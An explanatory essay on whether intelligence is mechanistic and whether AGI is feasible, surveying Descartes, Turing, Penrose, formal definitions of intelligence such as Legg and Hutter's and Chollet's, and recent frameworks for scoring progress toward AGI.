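# Can intelligence be mechanistic, and can artificial general intelligence be built?

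## What does it mean to say that intelligence is mechanistic and that AGI is feasible?

Mechanism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that intelligence is the work of physical parts acting on one another, with nothing left over for a soul or any other non-physical ingredient to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a machine able to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do. Writers on the subject often pass straight from one to the other: if a brain is a mechanism, then some other mechanism could do the same work, and engineers should be able to build it. That inference is longer than it looks. It contains five claims, each of which needs its own support:

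1. Physical parts and their interactions produce intelligence.
2. People can explain intelligence by describing those parts and interactions.
3. A computation can reproduce what intelligence does.
4. People could build a machine that does it.
5. Present methods of building AI will produce such a machine.

A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised interactions fully account for a behaviour. A simple example, which any competent workshop could build, shows how the claims fit together. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*: a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second, a lever that can stop it, and a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A mechanistic explanation names these parts, gives the job of each, and shows how together they light the lamp every third second while the lever is off. Turing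 pointed out that a short table, giving the next position for each present position and lever setting, captures everything the device will do, and that a digital computer holding the table can predict it.

People often grant one of these points about intelligence and dispute the next, though nobody would do so with the lamp. The points about intelligence don't necessarily follow from one another. A brain could be entirely physical and still be too intricate for anyone to explain. Engineers could also build an intelligent machine without an explanation of how intelligence works. Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they arrived at it largely by experiment.

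### Descartes and La Mettrie

René Descartes (1596–1650) held that animals and the human body are machines, but that the human mind is not. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a person. One was whether it could keep arranging words in new ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people say to it, as even the dullest person can. Descartes thought no craftsman could build a machine that did this, though one might build a machine that utters words, even words that suit what someone does to it, such as a cry when touched in a certain place.

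Descartes's other test was the range of things a machine could do. He thought a machine might do some things as well as people or better, but would break down at others. He argued that reason is an all-purpose instrument, while a machine needs a special arrangement of its organs for each action, so no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with everything that life brings. This argument is partly an estimate about engineering, and it assumes that every skill needs its own part.

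The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie (1709–51) answered with *Machine Man* in 1747. The summary of the Cambridge edition, La Mettrie (1996), describes the book as a serious, if polemical, attempt to show that thought is the product of the brain alone. La Mettrie praised Descartes for proving that animals are machines, and extended the claim to people. He observed that disease, sleep, drugs and food all alter the mind, as one would expect if thought were a bodily process. He held that people differ from apes as a planetary clock differs from an ordinary watch, by having more wheels and springs. He also thought a talking machine was no longer impossible, because the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already made an automatic flute player and a mechanical duck.

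La Mettrie's evidence supports some of these points better than others. Fever disturbs thought, which is good evidence that thought depends on the body. But it doesn't explain how the body produces thought, and La Mettrie admitted that observation ties thinking to matter without letting us see the links. He extrapolated the possibility of a talking machine from a mechanical flute player.

### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

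Neither man had an exact idea of what a machine can and cannot do. Turing supplied one in 1936 for one kind of work, calculation by rule. Logicians call such a procedure an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps, a person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. In the 1930s "computer" was a job title, and people with that job worked in much this way.

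A Turing machine is an idealised version of such a clerk. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. Three rules are enough to add one to any number in binary notation, if the head starts on the last digit:

- If the square holds 1, write 0, move one square to the left, and apply the rules again.
- If the square holds 0, write 1 and stop.
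- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven in binary, the head changes the last 1 to 0, moves left and does the same to the next 1. It then reaches a 0, changes it to 1 and stops, leaving 1100, which is twelve. Given 111, the head changes every 1 to 0, reaches the blank square to the left of the number and writes a 1 there, leaving 1000. The same three rules work for a number with a million digits, though no part of the device understands what a number is. Machines for harder tasks have longer lists of rules and a set of internal states, which allow the same symbol to lead to different actions at different stages.

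Turing also showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other by reading a description of it from its own tape. This is the logical basis of the modern computer. A universal machine needs only a new program to gain a new skill, which contradicts the assumption behind Descartes's test of range that a machine needs a new organ for each skill. Turing's result does not settle whether there is a program for everything that reason does.

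The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an effective method. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim without referring to machines. The main evidence for the thesis is that several very different attempts to make "effective method" precise picked out exactly the same functions. Kurt Gödel, whose theorems had reshaped logic a few years earlier, found Church's version unsatisfactory and apparently accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's. Nobody has strictly proved the thesis, since a proof would require a mathematically certain account of what human calculation involves.

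The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can work out by rote, but writers on AI often take it to show more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments Church and Turing gave for it do not support claims about simulating brains or other physical systems. Much of the confusion comes from the word "mechanical", which means "by an effective method" in logic but "in the manner of a machine" in ordinary speech. A brain could be a mechanism in the ordinary sense and still do things that no effective method can do. Concluding that a physical brain is computable therefore requires a claim about physics, usually the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.

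### Materialists who deny that a computer could do it

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that minds are physical but denies that computation can reproduce them. In a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) wrote that mental states depend on the same laws that govern inanimate objects. But he argues from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that conscious thought does not follow an algorithm, and he infers that the brain uses an undiscovered physical process that no computer can simulate.

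The position is consistent, so even someone who rejects the argument from Gödel can learn from it. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose (1996) imagined a toy universe whose development depends on whether certain algebraic equations have whole-number solutions. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer that question for every equation. The toy universe's future is completely fixed, but no computer could calculate it. Penrose does not suggest that our universe works like this. The example shows only that being governed by exact laws and being computable are different properties, so anyone who thinks the brain has both must argue for the second separately.

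Penrose does not rule out building an intelligent device, though he would rather not call it a machine. It would have to use the unknown physics, and nobody yet understands enough to design it even in principle. So a person can deny that computation is enough for intelligence and still leave open that people might one day build another kind of artificial intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe their view as a version of strict materialism and hold that AGI is impossible. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a system as complex as the brain, and that without a model there is nothing to program. From this doubt about explaining the brain, they conclude that a computer could not do the same work and that people could not build such a machine. Penrose's objection would hold even if we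 understood the brain perfectly, but Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain's workings would be impossible to compute if they were known. Their argument therefore depends largely on whether engineers can do without the model, for instance by training a system on examples, which is close to the experimental method that Turing allowed for.

### Feasible in principle and feasible in practice

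"People could build it" can mean that a machine is feasible in principle or that it is feasible in practice. A machine is feasible in principle if logic, mathematics and physics allow it. It is feasible in practice if people could also obtain the knowledge, time, data, computing power and energy required.

A procedure can be mechanical and still take far too long to carry out. To test whether a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case, a clerk can write out each combination of true and false for its variables and check them all. In principle this works for any formula. But each extra variable doubles the number of rows, and fifty variables give more than 10<sup>15</sup>. At one row per second, the clerk would need about 35 million years.

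Logic alone excludes very little. For example, a Turing machine that completed each step in half the time of the one before would finish infinitely many steps within twice the time of its first. It could settle questions that no ordinary Turing machine can. This description contains no contradiction, but nobody knows of any hardware that could speed up without limit, so feasibility in principle has to take physics into account.

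Turing kept the two senses apart in 1950. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about an imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. He asked whether "imaginable computers" would do well at the game, not whether existing ones would. The machine at Manchester University could store about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing expected a good player to need around a billion, roughly six thousand times as many. Engineers have long since closed that gap, but more storage would not remove the obstacle that Penrose describes.

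Turing also warned against attaching much importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, as people often did. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer designed in the nineteenth century but never completed, was to run on wheels and cards, yet in theory it could have computed whatever an electronic computer can, given enough storage and time. Any important similarity between brains and computers would therefore lie in how they function.

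### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence, as most AI researchers use the word, concerns what a system can do. Consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. People regularly confuse the two in public discussion. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence or want to know whether a machine has a soul.

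The philosopher John Searle separates the question of what a machine can do from the question of whether it is conscious. He grants that a computer could in principle simulate the activity of a brain, but denies that this would be enough to make the simulation conscious. Someone who agrees with him can expect machines that do everything people do and feel nothing. Penrose, by contrast, holds that a properly intelligent machine would have to be conscious, and that computation cannot properly simulate even the outward effects of consciousness. If consciousness affects behaviour in a way that no computation can match, a computer without it will fall short at some task. Otherwise, AGI could be built before anyone settles whether machines have experiences.

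### The term AGI, and language models

The researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used the phrase as the title of a 2007 book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, to set their aim apart from ordinary AI research. Most of that research produced narrow AI, systems that perform well on only one kind of task. In a passage that the broadcaster TRT World quotes, they described AGI as systems that understand and control themselves to a reasonable degree, can solve varied and complex problems in varied settings, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were made. The last condition is close to Descartes's test of range. The passage does not require a machine to equal people at nearly everything, as the looser current usage does, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

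Whether present methods will produce AGI is now largely a question about large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a program made of many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between these units so that the model learns from a vast quantity of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters it acquires an open-ended range of abilities, and he says AGI arrived with the first such models.

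Goertzel is less impressed, though he and the other early champions of AGI expected machines to surpass people one day. OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, suggesting that AGI might be at hand. After using it, Goertzel told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His judgement of one product leaves open what further work along the same lines might achieve. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, goes further. He thinks that machines can reach human-level intelligence but that language models are the wrong way to get there.

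## How has intelligence been defined so that a machine could have it?

Most definitions of intelligence were written with people in mind. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 of them: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to how well the agent achieves some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

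Legg and Hutter accept that no definition of intelligence is objectively the correct one. Theirs doesn't mention understanding, although 12 of the 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources mention understanding or comprehension. None of the 18 definitions from AI researchers mentions either. Legg and Hutter regard understanding as implicit in their definition because it helps an agent succeed. Someone who thinks a system could succeed without understanding anything will object that they have defined something other than intelligence.

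### Success across environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their one-sentence definition into a formula. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. A better agent would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased. The reward can stand for almost any goal, much as a trainer can use treats to teach a dog different tricks.

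The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that does the same for observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all of them.
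- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
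- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests often rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure.

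A world with only three environments is enough to show how much depends on the weights:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A gets 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. Agent B gets 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.20. A is therefore more intelligent, even though it fails completely in two of the three environments. If the first environment instead takes 6 bits and the third takes 2, B gets about 0.32 and A about 0.016, although neither agent behaves any differently.

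### The choice of reference machine

Such a reversal can happen because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another needs a page of rules. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to the complexity of anything. That hardly matters for a string of a trillion irregular digits, but in the example above, a change of four bits multiplied or divided an environment's weight by 16, which was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

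Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the problem is worse than that. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible universal intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its weights before it has seen anything are its universal prior, which depends on the reference machine.

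Leike and Hutter constructed a prior that puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. With this prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects at least a little reward from it, so it never learns that it could have departed without losing all future reward. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random.

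An AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when we measure it with another. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The priors in these proofs are rigged, and Leike and Hutter say that we should consider the reference machines that produce them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Making AIXI explore more can help it discover that a threat is empty, but its score will still depend on the reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one way to explore, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to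 its probability and acts as if it were true.

There is also no general way to calculate K. To be sure of having the shortest program, we would have to know what every shorter one does, but some of those programs run for ever, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore tried to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes complexity computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an intelligence test made of letter sequences, uses this approach. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter: m) has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter: d) has a complexity of 14. The test gave plausible results for people, but it covers only pattern recognition, whereas universal intelligence also covers action.

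### Efficiency in acquiring skills

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In people, chess draws on planning, memory and several kinds of learning, and many researchers had assumed that a machine would need them too. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that Deep Blue's engineers instead learned how to build a chess program, knowledge that was of little use except for similar board games. In his view, skill is a product of intelligence, but developers can also produce it by building in their own knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

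Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the main part of his formula is:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the useful information about the task that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. He then averages over possible courses of training and a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks that matter more to us.

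Generalisation difficulty measures how far the simplest solution to the training examples falls short of what new situations require. Suppose a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule labels negative numbers "false" and positive numbers "true", but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right. Chollet concludes that the shortest program that fits past examples may not be the best preparation for an uncertain future, which can require a longer one. This is in tension with Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor.

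Suppose two chess players are equally strong. Both began with priors of 0.1, and the tasks and the generalisation difficulty were the same for both. The first took in 0.9 units of experience, while the second had to repeat many lessons before learning them and took in 1.9. Priors and experience add up to 1.0 for the first player and 2.0 for the second. Dividing by these sums gives the first player twice the second's score, although an observer could not tell them apart just by watching them play.

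Chollet ties intelligence to a range of tasks because he doesn't think any intelligence is universal. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, all search algorithms do equally well on average over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all problems equally. Chollet's weights favour tasks that matter to people. He points out that people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple algorithm when asked for the longest route. To compare people and machines fairly, he proposes tests that assume only the knowledge people seem to have from birth about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

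This makes human intelligence the standard by choice, as Chollet openly says. He presents his definition as a useful one rather than the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, contains the similar judgement that efficiency in acquiring skills is surely a sign of intelligence but probably not all we mean by the word. Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula uses the lengths of shortest programs, so it has the same problems with computability and the reference machine.

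### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

AIXI has unlimited computing power, which no physical system will ever have. The AI researcher Pei Wang instead defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) breaks "insufficient knowledge and resources" into three conditions: the system is finite, it is open to new and unexpected input, and it works in real time. To adapt, the system has to use past experience to predict what will happen, and divide its limited resources among unlimited demands. Wang's program, NARS, draws tentative conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more arrives.

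Legg and Hutter object that these limits are either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has them, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone found a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person merely because its brain is smaller.

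The rat example counts against a definition that divides ability by resources, but Wang's definition doesn't have to be read that way. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) summarises his view as the claim that a system has more general intelligence if it can adapt to a wider class of environments within realistic limits. The rat and the person could then be equally intelligent. The other objection is harder to answer because it leads to a real disagreement about AIXI. Legg and Hutter place AIXI at the top of their scale, while Wang's definition implies that it isn't intelligent at all, because it never has to work with insufficient resources.

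Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, develops Wang's idea. He compares systems by the tasks they can complete, and counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can do everything the other can and more. The comparison includes how much data and energy a system needs to adapt. He defines AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already knows.

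Bennett also objects to measuring the intelligence of software by itself. Whether a program succeeds depends on its hardware and its surroundings, including the people who judge the result. A program that steers one car well will crash another whose left and right steering wires have been swapped. Bennett thinks that Legg, Hutter and Chollet all make this mistake, and that the dependence on a reference machine is a symptom of it. He proposes treating software, body and environment as one system, and preferring the hypothesis that rules out the least while still meeting the requirements. In his experiments, choosing hypotheses this way improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent compared with choosing the simplest one. The experiments involved only binary arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about intelligence in general.

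### The general factor in test scores

Psychologists started instead from test results. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others that seem unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor, g, contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers estimate g by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlations. This factor describes a pattern in the differences between people, but it doesn't explain what causes the pattern or how any one person solves a problem.

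Chollet compares g with physical fitness. If we tested many people at sprinting, swimming and throwing, we would expect the results to correlate, and could extract a general fitness factor from them. That factor wouldn't imply that a very fit person could cope with every physical environment, including the surface of Venus. Similarly, g could be general among the things people do without being general in any wider sense.

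Someone who gives a person an intelligence test assumes that the person has not practised the questions and isn't just a collection of tricks for answering them, but neither assumption is safe with a computer. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but its programmer had worked out how to solve them beforehand. Legg and Hutter note that such a machine could get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

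Language models nevertheless show a similar pattern of correlations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in models' scores on 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that scores on eight benchmarks were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. On a core set of five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, though the sample was only 19. The correlations remained positive after the researchers removed the effect of models' steady improvement over time.

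These findings do not show that the factor is the same as g in people. In the 2026 results, it was most closely related to tests that combine knowledge with difficult reasoning, and less closely to tests of writing short programs. A larger model with more training data may simply improve at everything. Correlations between scores are not enough to establish whether the factor indicates general intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has already learned, which is the question in the title of the 2023 work.

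### A calculator, a rat, a chess engine and a language model

The four approaches agree about a pocket calculator and disagree about almost everything else.

| System | Universal intelligence | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Adaptation within limits | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Very low | None, as it never learns | None | One skill only |
| Rat | Probably higher than the calculator or Deep Blue | Depends on the tasks chosen | A clear case | Needs tests designed for rats |
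| Deep Blue | Very low | None, as its builders supplied the skill | None | One skill only |
| Language model | Unknown | Depends on how we count its training | Partial | Present across models, but hard to interpret |

A calculator's perfect reliability doesn't help it qualify as intelligent. Chollet says that a sorting program proved correct is not generalising when it sorts a new list, because nothing about the list was uncertain. The same is true of a calculator doing a new sum.

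Deep Blue plays chess far better than any rat, but Legg and Hutter give it a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. A rat learns from rewards in many settings, so it should also score higher than Deep Blue. On Chollet's measure, a rat does well if we choose tasks like finding food in a maze, and badly if we choose tasks from human life. Bennett's comparison doesn't rank the rat against Deep Blue, because each can do something the other cannot.

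Language models are the hardest case. Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the program it produces, and it isn't obvious which of these a language model is. We could treat the training procedure as the learner and the finished model as its product, in which case the training text counts as experience. Or we could treat the finished model as the learner, since it can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, and then whatever it has already absorbed about the task counts as priors. Either way, the relevant training material counts in the denominator of Chollet's formula, so a high score requires tasks for which that material is little help. By Wang's definition, a model adapts while it uses what it reads in a conversation, but an ordinary model does not retain this afterwards unless someone adds a memory or trains it further. Bennett says that models such as GPT-4 struggle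 with novelty and always will, but this is a prediction about the technology and does not follow from the definition.

### Which definitions a mechanism can satisfy

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a nearly perfect machine is possible in principle. Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. Their proof uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise up to some fixed number of steps. The agent follows the table for those steps and can do anything afterwards. Because rewards in the distant future count very little toward the score, an agent with a long enough table loses almost nothing. Engineers can't use the proof to build such an agent, since no general procedure can work out AIXI's choices and the table would be impossibly large.

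Chollet would give such a table no credit for skills its maker had written into it, since there is nothing left for it to generalise. Wang would say it doesn't adapt. Their definitions concern how a system acquires its abilities as well as what it can do, but a mechanism could still meet either one. Chollet's learner is a program, and Wang has built a system meant to meet his own conditions. The general factor requires only a population of systems whose test scores correlate, and existing language models are already such a population.

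Definitions of intelligence that mention understanding may require more than measurable performance. Legg and Hutter argue that their measure already includes understanding if it makes a measurable difference to what an agent achieves, and that it is otherwise irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. This gives engineers a good reason not to treat understanding as a separate requirement, but a philosopher such as Searle could accept every score and still deny that the machine understands anything.

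## Is artificial general intelligence one coherent target?

"Artificial general intelligence" has meant different things from the start. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Shane Legg independently coined the phrase in 2001 for Goertzel's book. Companies and researchers have since defined it by several different tests. A machine could pass some of these tests and fail others, so whether AGI is feasible depends partly on which test we choose.

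### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on results and doesn't specify how a system works or whether it can learn. It also leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether physical work counts. The question of physical work matters because software alone could outperform every accountant and still be unable to change a wound dressing.

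The list of economically valuable work also changes, because once machines do some kind of work cheaply, people pay less for it and turn to other things. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that nobody could assess the definition, because testers would have to keep adding tasks. That seems too strong. Statistics on the jobs employers hand over to machines would be some evidence, although they would also reflect wages, laws and habits.

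OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a cruder economic test that defines AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects this test because a narrow technology can earn billions, as the iPhone has, without being generally intelligent.

### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that rates a system on two scales, performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes performance in this framework as how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

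One framework divides AGI into levels, the lowest of which is "Emerging". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the higher levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can also reach one of these levels in a single field. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso narrow AI. The framework rated the language models of about 2024 as Emerging AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent level.

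This framework classes breadth only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the percentile. A program that writes French better than half of all British adults may write it worse than almost anyone who works in French. The Levels framework compares machines with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, instead propose comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school.

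### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. Debates about AGI have otherwise made little use of research on human intelligence tests, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* remarks.

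Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 points, and 100 means AGI. The researchers applied the test to two OpenAI language models and published these scores in October 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
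| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test long-term memory storage, someone might ask the system to recall an address mentioned earlier that day, or the plot of a film from the previous weekend. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. It also scored zero on adaptation, a small part of on-the-spot reasoning. In one test of adaptation, the subject sorts cards and must work out the unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

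These results describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 unlikely within a year of publication. Their method is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed list of questions, so anyone can score a newer model, but two graders may disagree. The test leaves out motor skills, touch and the expertise needed for particular jobs. The standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests, because a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested. Many university graduates would presumably fall short.

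Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Burnell and colleagues about whether to count a system's tools when testing it. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long text or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which can make a system look more general than it is. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this is a little like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The same model could therefore fail a memory test by itself and pass as part of a larger product.

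Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Good tests are still scarce for these four. They propose reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty, and they illustrate this with hypothetical systems. One of these systems scores above the human median on all ten. Fewer than half of people would do so, because someone above the median on one faculty is often below it on another.

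### What an average hides

Adding up ten scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still be unable to store any memories, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) goes further by changing how the scores are combined.

Suppose that a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another. The arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.3. The harmonic mean, the inverse of the average of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, is 0.18. A system that scores 0.5 on both abilities gets 0.5 by all three methods. All three are cases of one formula:

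M<sub>p</sub> = (average of s<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s stands for each score in turn. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more heavily. Fourati takes the average of M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 falls from 58 per cent to 24 and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (Fourati starts from 58 for GPT-5, although the scores in the table above add up to 57.)

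The objection to simple averaging is sound, but the new figures depend on arbitrary choices. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved that figure. When p is negative, a single zero brings the score close to zero, so a system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would get less than 40 per cent overall.

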